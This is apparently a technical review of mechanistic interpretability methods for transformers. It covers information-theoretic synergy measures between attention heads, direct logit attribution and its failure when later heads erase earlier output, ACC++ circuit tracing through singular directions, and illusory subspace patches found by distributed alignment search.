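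For every pair of heads, they computed two of the 16 atoms. Persistent synergy is information that is synergistic at one token and still synergistic at the next, and persistent redundancy is the equivalent for redundant information. They averaged each over all pairs that include a given head, ranked the heads on both, and subtracted the redundancy rank from the synergy rank to get the synergy-redundancy rank. This rank is relative to the other heads in the same model, so a head near the top could still have more redundancy than synergy.

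In all the model families, the middle layers ranked as the most synergistic and the early and late layers as the most redundant. This pattern was absent at the start of Pythia-1B's training and emerged gradually. Training must therefore contribute to it, but this doesn't rule out common input, just as the random-weight controls for correlations don't.

To see whether the high-ranking heads matter, the researchers disabled heads one after another and measured how far the model's next-token probabilities moved. Disabling the most synergistic heads first changed the predictions more than disabling heads in random order. They also added random noise to the weights of a quarter of the heads and tested the models on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. Accuracy fell most when the noise was in the most synergistic quarter and least when it was in the most redundant quarter.

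The last experiment trained only half the heads of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, with five runs for each choice of heads. With reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers, training the more synergistic half gave better results on MATH than training a random half (Hedges' g of about 1.4) or the more redundant half (about 5.0). Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread between runs, so a value of 5 means that the groups hardly overlap, but the gain in accuracy could still be small. When the model learned from worked solutions instead, the choice of heads made no significant difference.

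*Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* uses the same two atoms and reports similar results. In Qwen3-8B, the heads with the most synergy relative to redundancy were concentrated in the middle layers, and removing such heads from Gemma 3 12B reduced accuracy more than removing random ones. However, the pattern across layers showed a gradual transition when the researchers included only MLP blocks, and a sharper peak in the middle-to-late layers when they added attention.

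These experiments are good evidence that the ranking identifies heads that matter to the model's behaviour. But most of those heads are in the middle layers, so removing random heads is not a close comparison. The middle layers may be more important for mathematics, whatever the synergy of their heads. Comparing high-synergy and low-synergy heads from the same layers would address this. Even then, ablation would show that the heads matter, not that high-synergy pairs interact.

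### Does synergy indicate interaction?

Riedl and Rosas make a reasonable case for the decomposition. Researchers often describe AI systems as more than the sum of their parts without a shared definition, and simpler measures such as mutual information can't distinguish synergy from redundancy. Requiring synergistic information about a stated target makes such claims testable. Rosas also worked on the synergistic-core study, so this isn't an independent endorsement.

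Another advantage of this approach is how it treats common input. In three models including GPT-2, *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) tested triples of first-layer heads, which share their input but can't interact. It found only redundancy in these triples, although it defines synergy differently.

But synergy doesn't require interaction. *Considering dynamical synergy and integrated information* (Varley, 2024) compares two simple systems. In one, two unrelated switches each flip at every step. In the other, two bits change at random but keep the same parity, so they always stay equal or always stay different, depending on how they started. Only the parity system has information in the whole that is missing from the parts, yet MMI assigns one bit of synergy to both. The unrelated switches receive it because predicting their joint next state requires knowing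 the current state of both.

Attention heads could produce the same false synergy. The following values are new calculations for invented Gaussian signals, each of which has a correlation of 0.8 with its own value one token earlier. If both heads have the same statistics and the signals look the same forwards and backwards in time, the persistent redundancy is $I(x_t; y_{t+1})$ and the persistent synergy is

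$$I(x_t, y_t;\, x_{t+1}, y_{t+1}) - 2I(x_t, y_t;\, x_{t+1}) + 2I(x_t;\, x_{t+1}) - I(x_t;\, y_{t+1})$$

where $x$ and $y$ are the output lengths of the two heads.

| Pair of heads | Real interaction? | Correlation at the same token | Persistent redundancy (bits) | Persistent synergy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | No | 0 | 0 | 1.47 |
| Common input | No | 0.65 | 0.23 | 1.25 |
| One reads the other at the same token | Yes | 0.65 | 0.23 | 1.25 |
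| Each affects the other at the next token | Yes | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.63 |

The unrelated heads have the most synergy, and the heads that affect each other at the next token have the least. In the latter, each signal is 0.62 times its own previous value plus 0.28 times the other's previous value, plus noise. Common input raises redundancy, as hoped, but so does interaction. The two middle rows are identical because a head that reads another at the same token can produce exactly the same statistics as two heads with a shared source. Reading at the same token is the usual way for one head to affect another within a run, so the method can't distinguish the interaction that matters most for circuits from a shared source.

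Liardi, Sas and colleagues (2025), in *Simple physical systems as a reference for multivariate information dynamics*, found something similar for two randomly moving particles joined by a spring. With no spring, the information about their future positions was half synergistic and half redundant. As the spring became stiffer, the synergistic share fell, because the particles' positions became more correlated. The share rose with stiffness only when the researchers intervened to randomize the starting positions, which removed this correlation, and then only over short times. They suggest that MMI synergy is better understood as complementarity than as interaction. Pedro Mediano, who helped develop integrated information decomposition, worked on both this study and the one on language models.

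The synergistic core may therefore consist of middle-layer heads whose activity persists from token to token but varies fairly independently of other heads. That could explain why losing those heads does more damage, since other heads would be less able to replace them, but it would not mean that the core heads interact more.

Common input can also create synergy. Barrett (2014), in *Exploration of synergistic and redundant information sharing*, shows that a source uncorrelated with the target can add information by explaining the noise in another source. Suppose head A has a correlation of 0.6 with some later quantity. A also has a correlation of 0.6 with head B, because the same disturbance affects both heads. B is uncorrelated with the later quantity, so B alone provides no information about it. A alone provides 0.32 bits, but the two together provide 0.60, because B helps separate the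 disturbance from the useful part of A. MMI counts the extra 0.27 bits as synergy, although neither head affects the other.

The recordings add to the uncertainty because they capture the length of each head's output vector but leave out its direction, as Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge. The heads could also affect each other through the generated text.

### Other measures and a suitable control

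It is not entirely clear which definition of redundancy the synergistic-core study used. Its methods section gives Williams and Beer's original formula, which takes the smaller contribution for each value of the target and then averages, but Riedl and Rosas write that the study used MMI. For Varley's unrelated switches, with the joint future as a single target, both definitions give one bit of redundancy and one bit of synergy, because both depend on how much information each source provides, not on whether the sources provide the same information.

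Other definitions avoid this error. BROJA classifies the information from each switch as unique, so the synergy is zero. Varley recommends another definition that can distinguish the switches from the parity system, though it sometimes produces negative amounts of information, which are hard to interpret. Barrett proved that several definitions reduce to MMI when the signals are Gaussian and the target has one dimension, but this proof does not cover the joint future of two heads, which has two dimensions.

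Riedl and Rosas write that no definition is best for every purpose, and advise researchers to repeat an analysis with a second definition that could give a different result. They also recommend testing the whole procedure on functions with known answers. One of these functions has a target that simply contains both sources, the same problem as in the example of the unrelated switches.

A better definition would still need a comparison with unrelated heads. Varley tried this kind of comparison on one person's brain scans by shifting one region's recording in time relative to another's, for 1,000 pairs of regions. Like phase shuffling, this breaks only the relation between the signals. Synergy often increased, and the change correlated at 0.97 with how much information the two regions had originally shared. Varley concludes that MMI "should probably not continue to be used in its current form".

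The same test would be easy to run on the recordings from language models. If shifting one head's activity did not lower the synergy of middle-layer pairs, that synergy would not be evidence of interaction. A drop could still be due to common input, as with phase shuffling.

Measuring synergy by intervention is more informative. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) takes ten heads from GPT-2's indirect-object circuit, ablates them in all 1,024 combinations, and records the logit difference each time. Synergy here means an effect that a group of heads has together but its members do not have separately. It was strongest between the induction and S-inhibition heads, at 0.383, with a redundancy of 0.003. Heads 4.11, 9.9 and 10.0 had little effect when ablated alone but contributed substantially in pairs.

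Measuring synergy by ablation avoids the problem of the unrelated switches, because a pair counts as synergistic only if removing both heads has an effect that the separate removals don't explain. But ablation measures this effect on the model's output, not on the other head. If a later neuron responds only when two heads have both written to the stream, ablation will show strong synergy between them even though neither head affects the other.

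## A head whose output is erased by later heads

Ablation measures how much the model's output depends on a head, but it takes a separate run for every head or combination of heads. Direct logit attribution estimates every component's contribution from one ordinary run. The estimate can mislead when a later component removes what an earlier one wrote. This removal is a real interaction, but it takes the one form that the corrections from brain research would delete.

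### Direct logit attribution

A token's logit is the dot product of the final residual stream with that token's column of the unembedding matrix, after a last normalization step has rescaled the stream. Because the stream is a sum, the logit is a sum too. If $o_c$ is the output of component $c$ at the last position, $u_t$ is the column for token $t$ and $\rho$ is the factor by which the normalization divides the stream, the component's direct contribution is

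$$\mathrm{DLA}_c(t) = \frac{o_c \cdot u_t}{\rho}$$

Apart from fixed bias terms, the contributions of the embedding and all components add up exactly to the logit. Analysts usually subtract a component's contribution to one token's logit from its contribution to another's. A head that adds 1 to the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" multiplies the odds of "Mary" over "John" by about 2.7.

The method is still in wide use. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) splits each head's contribution further, by the earlier token it came from. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) uses direct contributions to find heads that retrieve an answer from earlier text without copying it word for word. Methods based on attention weights miss these heads.

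The formula measures only a head's direct effect on the logit and ignores how later components respond to the head's output. Suppose a head raises a token's logit by 2.0, and a later head reads this output and writes back part of its negative, lowering the logit by 1.8. The attributions are 2.0 and −1.8, but removing the first head would lower the logit by only 0.2. The formula can also understate a head's effect. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), a study of sign errors in mathematics, late attention heads in Google's Gemma had a direct contribution of zero, but ablating them still changed how strongly the model favoured the wrong sign, because they acted only through later MLP blocks.

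### Six heads that remove one head's output

Elhage and colleagues had only seen hints that components free up space in this way. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a concrete case in GELU-4L, a small model with four layers of eight heads and a stream of 512 numbers. To follow a head's output through the model, they used the projection ratio,

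$$\mathrm{PR}(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|b\|^2}$$

where $b$ is the head's output and $a$ is either the stream at some later point or the output of another component. If $a$ is the stream, a ratio of 1 means that the output is still fully present and 0 means that it is gone. If $a$ is another component's output, a negative ratio means that the component writes against the head.

The researchers ran 300 random samples of the training data through the model. The ratio for the output of L0H2 (head 2 of layer 0) stayed at about 1 until the end of layer 1, then fell to 0.12 after the attention step in layer 2. Six of the eight heads in layer 2 consistently wrote in the opposite direction to L0H2, and their summed output had a median ratio of −0.907. The middle half of the values ran from −1.128 to −0.700, so the six heads sometimes removed more than L0H2 had written.

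Six later heads write the opposite of L0H2's output, but this doesn't prove that they interact with it. L0H2's function is unclear, though it resembles heads that carry information about token position. The six heads could also respond to position and happen to write the opposite, in which case common input would explain the pattern.

To test this, Janiak and colleagues subtracted L0H2's output from the value inputs of the erasing heads. They left the queries and keys unchanged, so the heads attended to the same tokens, and all other components still received L0H2's original output. The ratio after layer 2's attention step rose from 0.12 to 0.91. They estimate that about 85 percent of the erasure in that layer depends on this path. If the six heads had merely responded to position, they would have kept writing the same vector, so the result is strong evidence of a direct interaction.

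The subtraction removes all of L0H2's output, including the part that is the same on every text. The result therefore shows that the later heads respond to L0H2, but not whether they respond to how its output changes from one text to the next or mostly cancel the constant part.

### A contribution that ignores the prompt

Janiak and colleagues then built prompts on which direct logit attribution would overstate L0H2's contribution. They looked for tokens whose unembedding directions align with the head's output. For each token, they wrote a prompt with that token as the natural continuation.

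| Prompt | Top prediction | Second prediction | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the" | "bottom" | "top" | 1.07 |
| "I went to university at Michigan" | "State" | "University" | 1.89 |
| The start of a Python class, ending in "def" | Two underscores | "get" | 3.02 |
| "The church I go to is the Seventh-day Adventist" | "Church" | "church" | 0.94 |

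On all four prompts, the attribution suggests that L0H2 helps the model choose the right token. The researchers then replaced L0H2's input with each of 300 samples of unrelated text of the same length, and its contribution hardly changed. The head favours "bottom" over "top" whether or not the text mentions a cupboard. When they did the same with the four other heads with the largest contributions on each prompt, those contributions changed a great deal.

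This test shows that L0H2 doesn't use the prompt, but not that later heads erase its output. A head that ignores the prompt could push constantly towards a common word, and that push could reach the output as a useful bias. The projection ratios are the evidence that most of L0H2's push doesn't reach the output.

Janiak and colleagues recommend averaging attributions over prompts with different correct answers, so that a constant push towards one token cancels out, and checking the results with activation patching. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) follows the second recommendation. It uses attribution to find heads that suppress digits already present in a row or column of a grid, then confirms their role by replacing their outputs with averages.

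Attribution seems least reliable for early components, whose output has to pass through the most layers. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, trained a model with GPT-2 Small's architecture and found that a vector written before the second layer kept only about a tenth of its direction by the end, compared with up to eight tenths for one written in the last third of the model. Across eighteen models, the contributions against the predicted token added up to a median of seven times the net contribution in its favour. Much of this opposition could be erasure, but not all of it, since components can push in opposite directions without reading each other's output. Ahmad and colleagues suspect that earlier studies found compensating components only in late layers because they relied on direct logit attribution.

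### Why following one path sharpens the correlation

If the six heads erase L0H2's output, their contributions to the logits should be negative when L0H2's is positive. The researchers checked this on 30 samples of training text, using the difference between the model's top two predictions at every position, which gave roughly 30,000 data points. In an early version of the analysis, the correlation between L0H2's contribution and the six heads' total contribution was only −0.159. It was −0.716 when the analysis included only the part of the six heads' output that came from L0H2 through the value path. Janiak and colleagues later published a correlation of −0.702 for this path, with a slope of −0.613, so on average the path removed about 61 percent of L0H2's apparent contribution.

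The difference between −0.159 and −0.716 is easy to explain. Let $w$ be L0H2's contribution, $P$ the part of the erasers' contribution that depends on it, and $N$ everything else they contribute. If $N$ is unrelated to $w$, adding it leaves the covariance unchanged and only increases the spread, so

$$\frac{\mathrm{corr}(w,\, P+N)}{\mathrm{corr}(w,\, P)} = \frac{\mathrm{sd}(P)}{\mathrm{sd}(P+N)} = \frac{0.159}{0.716} \approx 0.22$$

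Squaring this gives 0.05, so on this assumption, which the researchers did not test, erasing L0H2 accounts for about 5 percent of the variance in what the six heads contribute. The rest of their contribution makes the erasure hard to see.

An analyst searching for interactions by correlation alone would probably have missed this one. Llama heads in the same layer, which cannot interact, had an average correlation of about 0.19, though by a different measure.

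The analysis calculates $P$ from L0H2's output, so the two would be correlated even if the later heads amplified that output. The stronger correlation is therefore not independent proof that the heads interact. The sign and slope are more useful because they show that the later heads oppose L0H2 and by how much.

### What orthogonalization would delete

The measures from electrophysiology have difficulty detecting erasure. The later head writes along the same direction as the earlier head, with the opposite sign and at the same token position. The lag-based measures give zero for exactly opposed signals. Orthogonalization also misses erasure, because it removes from one signal any scaled copy of the other, and the erasing output is only a scaled copy.

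In an invented example, one head adds $w$, with variance 1, along some direction, and a later head partly erases it by adding $e = -0.9w + n$, where $n$ is independent of $w$ and has variance 0.19. The correlation between $w$ and $e$ is −0.9. Orthogonalizing $e$ against $w$ leaves only $n$, which removes all trace of the interaction. Two heads that respond with opposite signs to a common input can have the same correlation, and orthogonalization treats them the same way.

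| Pair | Real interaction? | Correlation | After orthogonalization | After removing $w$ from the second head's input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writer and eraser | Yes | −0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Common input with opposite signs | No | −0.9 | 0 | −0.9 |

The last column shows the correlation between the second head's new output and the original $w$. Only this test, which Janiak and colleagues ran, separates the two pairs.

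Brain researchers know that orthogonalization can over-correct. *A biophysical model of dynamic balancing of excitation and inhibition* describes a simulated brain in which all functional connectivity comes from the simulated neurons rather than leakage. Orthogonalization still greatly affected the correlations between the simulated regions when they were highly synchronized.

Evidence from real brains is harder to interpret. In *Assessing Strengths and Limitations of Magnetoencephalography Source Imaging With Intracerebral EEG*, Afnan, Fratello and colleagues (2026) recorded nine epilepsy patients simultaneously with MEG and with electrodes inside the brain, then compared the two methods' connection maps. The median correlation between the maps was 0.37 for plain amplitude correlation, 0.23 after orthogonalization, and 0.02 for a version of the weighted phase lag index. The loss of real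 zero-lag interactions could explain the drop, but leakage may also have inflated the 0.37, because nearby sites leak into each other and probably interact more.

There are two gentler corrections. One is the "innovations" approach mentioned in *Task-Evoked Dynamic Network Analysis Through Hidden Markov Modeling*, which predicts each signal from the past of all the signals and then estimates the correction from the prediction errors. It would still remove the eraser's response to what L0H2 writes at the current token, because the past can't predict that response and it therefore stays in the prediction errors.

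*Investigating complex networks with inverse models* (2014) calculates the leakage from the known method of estimating the sources instead of from correlations in the data. This avoids what the paper calls the "overcorrection bias" of orthogonalization, and it is the better model for work on transformers. Separate recordings of each head's output contain no leakage, so they need no correction. Orthogonalizing them would remove only common input and real interactions, with no way to tell how much of each.

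### Cancellation in larger models

Janiak and colleagues studied one head in one small model. Later work has found similar cancellation in much larger models, though there is weaker evidence that erasing earlier output is the function of this cancellation rather than a side effect.

In the clearest example, a few of the stream's coordinates have values hundreds of times larger than normal at a few tokens. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces these values in Llama and Qwen models. Llama 2 7B has 64 blocks, counting attention and MLP blocks separately. Block 4 writes the extreme values, which stay in the stream until block 62 adds values of matching size and opposite sign. This evidence is observational, but the extreme values dominate the stream at those tokens, so it is hard to see what else the late block could be responding to.

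Cancellation between neighbouring layers is much more widespread. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what each layer adds to the residual stream with what the next layer adds. In five of seven model families, the cosine between the two averaged about −0.2. Random vectors with as many dimensions as those in Llama 3.1 8B would rarely reach even −0.05. To rule out a common cause, they scaled one layer's output up or down in the next layer's input, and the opposition rose and fell almost in proportion. They suggest that each layer adds candidate features and the next removes those that don't fit the context, but they did not test this explanation.

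Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026), in *Closed Gates Leak*, replaced a layer's output with other vectors of the same length and measured how strongly the next layer wrote against each. In the six models with the clearest cancellation, 55 to 70 percent of it would remain if the next layer opposed the real output only as much as it opposes a random direction. If it opposed the real output only as much as it opposes a random draw from the layer's usual range of outputs, 88 to 102 percent would remain. Very little of the opposition therefore depended on what the layer had written for that particular token. These figures exclude each layer's average output and five unusually large coordinates.

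Most of the opposition comes from the gates in gated MLP blocks. Each neuron multiplies a value it reads from the stream by a gate, which is slightly negative instead of zero when closed. A neuron that writes along the direction it reads therefore adds back a small negative copy of what it read. When Dam and Gopalakrishnan set these negative values to zero in one block at a time, the average cosine in Llama 3.2 1B went from −0.22 to +0.03.

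The neighbouring layers pass the test for a direct interaction, but the test can't distinguish a component that responds to something in particular from one that counteracts nearly everything it reads. The leak can't explain Janiak and colleagues' result, because the erasers are attention heads. But the study did not compare L0H2's output with random vectors of the same length, so those heads might write against many other vectors just as strongly.

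## Finding the directions through which GPT-2 heads communicate

Janiak and colleagues could test six heads for a response to L0H2 because they already knew which head's output was disappearing. More often, an analyst starts with a head that attends to an interesting token and wants to know which earlier components caused this. In GPT-2 Small, a head in layer 9 has 118 candidates: the embedding, 108 heads and 9 MLP blocks. Nearly all of them write something that the head reads, so checking whether a component contributes at all rules out very few. The head's weights narrow the search because they determine which directions in the residual stream can affect its attention, and how strongly.

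### Splitting an attention score into 64 terms

A head's score for a destination token $i$ and a source token $j$ is $x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j$. In GPT-2 Small the query-key matrix $W_{QK}$ has 768 rows and 768 columns, but it is the product of a query matrix and a key matrix that share only 64 dimensions. A singular value decomposition (SVD) therefore splits it into at most 64 simple terms:

$$W_{QK} = \sum_{k=1}^{64} \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top$$

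The vectors $u_k$ have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, and so are the vectors $v_k$. The singular value $\sigma_k$ is the strength of the term. The score becomes

$$x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j = \sum_{k=1}^{64} \sigma_k\, (u_k \cdot x_i)(v_k \cdot x_j)$$

A term is large only if the destination token's vector has a large component along $u_k$ and the source token's vector has a large component along $v_k$.

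The stream vector $x_i$ is the sum of the outputs of earlier components, so each term splits further into one contribution per component. Suppose $\sigma_k$ is 5 and the source token's vector has a component of 2 along $v_k$. If head 8.6 wrote 1.5 along $u_k$ at the destination token and head 7.9 wrote −0.5, they contribute 5 × 1.5 × 2 = 15 and 5 × (−0.5) × 2 = −5 to the score. The split is exact as long as the analyst includes the bias terms and keeps the normalization's scaling factor at its actual value.

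A query component can influence attention only when an earlier token contains something for it to match. For example, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), which divides up the weights differently, describes a query component that is highly active on some forms of the verb "to be" but is not causally important on all of them.

### Sparse attention decomposition

In *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, Franco and Crovella (2024) found that a few of the 64 terms often account for most of the score. They defined the noise as the largest set of terms that add up to zero or less, and the signal as the remaining terms. The signal usually had 20 terms or fewer, and often only two or three, both for 256 indirect-object prompts and for general text.

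These counts are weaker evidence than they seem, because the rule also gives small counts for random terms. If the 64 terms were independent random numbers with equal variance, about 4 would count as signal when the total was one standard deviation above zero, and about 9 when it was two (calculated for this report). The same terms also recur from prompt to prompt, which is more convincing. The S-inhibition head 8.6 consistently used about six terms, and the previous-token head 4.11 mainly used one. The duplicate-token head 3.0 used a broad set, which makes sense for a head that has to compare whole tokens.

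To trace a circuit, Franco and Crovella looked at cases where a head gave more than half of its attention to one token. They measured how much each earlier head had written along the signal directions, kept the smallest set of heads that supplied 70 percent of the total, and repeated the procedure for each of those heads. They started from the three name movers. Head 8.6 stood out as a source for both 9.9 and 10.0, as Wang and colleagues had also found. When they included all 64 terms, many heads had high scores and the established links did not stand out.

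When filtered to its most frequent edges, the trace had a precision of 0.52 and a recall of 0.69 against the published circuit. About half of the heads it found were in that circuit, and it missed about three in ten of the circuit's heads. Some of the mismatch could reflect real contributors that the earlier work overlooked, since almost all the tested edges affected the model's output. Subtracting an edge's signal from the residual stream lowered the logit difference, and adding a second copy raised it. These edits barely changed the residual stream vector, whose cosine similarity with the original generally stayed above 0.999.

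### ACC++: explaining the attention weight

The 2024 method explains a token's score, but attention depends on how that score compares with the scores of other tokens. A component that raises every token's score equally has no effect on attention. *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) partly addresses this with a method called attention-causal communication (ACC). ACC searches for the smallest set of earlier components, and the smallest set of directions, without which the head would not have attended to the token. To simplify the calculation, it replaces the softmax with the difference between the token's score and the average score of the others. That difference also grows when a component lowers the score of a token the head was already ignoring, which barely changes attention.

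ACC++, which Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, introduced, uses the attention weight itself. It has four steps:

1. Choose a head and a pair of tokens with a high attention weight.
2. Split the destination token's vector into the outputs of all earlier components.
3. Project each output onto each direction $u_k$. Every combination of a component and a direction is a candidate signal, so a head in layer 9 of GPT-2 Small has 118 × 64 = 7,552 candidates.
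4. Rank the candidates by their effect on the attention weight, then remove them from the top down until the weight falls below a threshold.

The removed candidates are the signals that explain the attention. A second search does the same on the source side with the directions $v_k$. This search removes a candidate from every token that competes for the head's attention.

The ranking uses integrated gradients, a method that raises all the scores gradually from zero to their actual values and adds up each candidate's effect along the way. If candidate $i$ contributes $C_{ij}$ to the score of token $j$, and $p_j(t)$ is the attention on token $j$ at stage $t$, then its effect on the chosen token $s$ is

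$$\mathrm{IG}_i = \frac{1}{\sqrt{64}} \int_0^1 p_s(t) \Big( C_{is} - \sum_j p_j(t)\, C_{ij} \Big)\, dt$$

The bracket compares the candidate's contribution to the chosen token's score with its attention-weighted average contribution across all tokens. A candidate that raises every score equally gets zero, and tokens that receive little attention have little effect on the average.

The threshold for the indirect-object prompts is 2.5 times the weight each token would get if the head spread its attention evenly. If the head can attend to 16 tokens, the threshold is 2.5/16, or 0.156.

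To build a circuit for one prompt, ACC++ starts with the components that contribute directly to the logit of the right answer. It finds the signals behind each head's attention, moves to the components that wrote them, and repeats this until no attention is left to explain. All the vectors come from one ordinary run of the model, and the removals are arithmetic on the stored numbers.

This arithmetic is a version of the test for a direct interaction, so input shared by two heads can't create a false edge between them. When both heads respond to the same text, they get an edge only if the earlier head wrote something that affects the later head's attention.

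### Results on the indirect-object task

ACC++ produced much smaller circuits than ACC, with these averages per prompt:

| Model | Nodes, ACC | Nodes, ACC++ | Edges, ACC | Edges, ACC++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 |
| Pythia-160M | 123 | 76 | 354 | 147 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 688 | 87 | 7,086 | 215 |

A node is a component at a particular token position, so these numbers are not comparable with the 26 heads of the published circuit. The smaller circuits matched the reference circuits about as well as the larger ones did, which suggests that many of the extra edges were unnecessary. Most signals used just one singular direction. Changing the signals affected the model's performance more than changing random ones, even though it barely changed the residual stream vectors.

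Franco and colleagues also gave a language model the 40 text excerpts where each signal was strongest and had it write a short description of the signal. A judge model then used the description to try to distinguish 20 of those excerpts from 20 random ones. By this test, 63 percent of the signals in GPT-2 Small were interpretable, compared with 50 percent in Pythia and 31 percent in Gemma. These percentages may be somewhat too high, because the 20 strong excerpts were among those used to write the description.

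ACC++ also leaves out some real interactions. Its edges show where a head attends but not what it copies from there. The six heads that erase L0H2's output respond to it through their value inputs, so ACC++ would draw no edge for that response. It doesn't trace what caused an MLP block to write a signal. And if another component erases part of what head 8.6 wrote before 9.9 reads it, the calculation still attributes the full amount to 8.6, a weakness it shares with direct logit attribution.

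### Different signals for different prompts

Because ACC++ builds a separate circuit for each prompt, it can show differences between prompts that an average would hide. Franco and colleagues prepared 3,000 indirect-object prompts, 100 for each combination of 15 wordings and two name orders. They grouped the resulting circuits by how many edges and singular directions they shared. GPT-2 Small's circuits split cleanly into two groups, depending on whether the indirect object or the subject came first in the opening clause. Pythia's circuits grouped by wording instead, and Gemma's did not group clearly by either wording or name order.

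Both families of GPT-2 circuits include the name mover head 9.9, but it receives different signals in each. In the prompt "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads write a signal to "Kelly" that is automatically described as "second item in a parallel pair", and head 8.6 writes a matching signal to the final "to". Head 9.9 then attends to "Kelly". This cue can't work when the indirect object comes first, and the signals in that case have more general descriptions that refer to repetition and parallel structure. The comparison uses only one representative circuit from each family, so it doesn't establish how consistent the difference is.

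### The mixing is known, but the features are not

Source separation in brain recordings requires estimating how to undo the mixing. This is unnecessary in a transformer, because the analyst can record each component's output separately and knows the exact matrices through which later heads read the sum of these outputs. It is still an open question whether the singular directions correspond to the features the model uses.

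They need not correspond, because singular directions are always at right angles and features often are not. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, trained a small model with 20 features in 10 dimensions. Its one attention head had to attend when a certain feature was present in the query token and another in the key token. After training, the strongest pair of singular vectors lined up with those two features, and the two features had moved to right angles with all the others. They also proved that a head that looks for a single pair of features reads along

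$$u \propto \Sigma^{-1} x$$

where $x$ is the direction of the wanted feature and $\Sigma$ is the sum of $x x^\top$ over all the features in the query tokens. If the features are spread evenly in all directions, $u$ is the same as $x$.

Otherwise, the head reads along a different direction from the one in which the feature is written. Suppose a two-dimensional stream contains two features 60 degrees apart, and a head uses only the first. The formula gives a direction 30 degrees from the first feature and perpendicular to the second, so the head responds only to the first. Electrophysiologists use a formula of the same form in beamforming, which estimates one source's activity from many sensors. There, $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the recordings and $x$ is the pattern that the source produces across the sensors. Electrophysiologists have to calculate this filter, but a trained head may already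 contain it in its weights.

The evidence for real models is less direct. Alignment predicts that a few terms will dominate each attention score, and the study found this in GPT-2 and Pythia. But other arrangements of features might also produce sparse scores.

### A patch that works through an unused pathway

An optimizer can also find the direction. Distributed alignment search (DAS) starts with an arbitrary direction and adjusts it until patching along it changes the model's answer in the intended way. The patch replaces only the activation's component along that direction with its value from another prompt. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a patch can succeed through a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

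A simplified version of their example has three hidden values, $h_1 = x$, $h_2 = 0$ and $h_3 = x$, and the output is $h_2 + h_3$. The first value is not connected to the output. The second is connected but always zero, so all the information passes through the third. The model runs on $x = 1$, where the hidden vector is $(1, 0, 1)$. The analyst then patches in values from a run on $x = -1$, where the hidden vector is $(-1, 0, -1)$.

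Patching along a unit vector $v$ changes $h$ to $h + (v \cdot h' - v \cdot h)\, v$, where $h'$ is the vector from the other run. For the shared diagonal of the first two values, $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, the projections are $v \cdot h' = -1/\sqrt{2}$ and $v \cdot h = 1/\sqrt{2}$, so the patch adds $-\sqrt{2}\, v = (-1, -1, 0)$.

| Patched | Hidden values afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
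| $h_1$ | (−1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_2$ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_1$ and $h_2$ in full | (−1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The diagonal of $h_1$ and $h_2$ | (0, −1, 1) | 0 |
| $h_3$ | (1, 0, −1) | −1 |

The value $h_1$ differs between the two runs but can't affect the output, so Makelov and colleagues call its direction disconnected. They call the direction of $h_2$ dormant because $h_2$ can affect the output but never differs between the runs. Patching along the diagonal uses the difference in $h_1$ to push $h_2$ to −1, a value it never has on any input. In their version, $h_2$ has twice the weight, and the diagonal patch has the same effect on the output as patching $h_3$. An analyst who tried only the diagonal would wrongly conclude that the first two values carry the information. Patching both values in full has no effect, which exposes the mistake.

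An intervention is usually the evidence that settles whether an interaction is real or comes from mixing, but here the intervention itself creates the effect.

### Experiments on names and facts

The same thing can happen in an MLP block. In GPT-2 Small, the block's output matrix maps 3,072 neurons to 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on the stream. Makelov and colleagues studied the block in layer 8, which runs after the S-inhibition heads and before the name movers. The main signal from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers is whether the repeated name came first or second.

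They used DAS to find one direction for this signal among the block's neurons and another in the stream after layer 8. They took a third from the gradient of the name movers' attention scores, which depends on the name movers' own weights. Then they patched between prompts that differed only in the order of the names. A figure above 100 percent for the logit difference means that, on average, the model gave the wrong name a higher logit than the right one.

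| Patched at the last token | Logit difference removed | Preferences reversed |
|---|---|---|
| All neurons of the MLP block | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP direction from DAS | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Stream direction from DAS | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Direction from the name movers' weights | 111.5% | 45.1% |
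| The same, without its disconnected part | 106.5% | 40.6% |

For the stream directions, the disconnected part is the part that the name movers' query matrices map to zero. The MLP direction behaves like the diagonal in the example. Patching along it removes almost half of the logit difference, while patching the entire block removes none, and most of its effect depends on a part that can't reach the stream. Makelov and colleagues also trained a direction in a block with random weights, which can't have learned anything about names, and that direction had an even stronger effect. This is the best evidence that the MLP direction reflects the block's location in the network more than what the block does.

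The stream direction passed the same checks, and only the S-inhibition heads wrote different amounts along it for the two name orders. This suggests a simpler explanation for part of the difference between GPT-2's two circuit families, whose signals to head 9.9 at the last token have a negative cosine similarity. The same mechanism could produce this if its signal has opposite signs for the two name orders.

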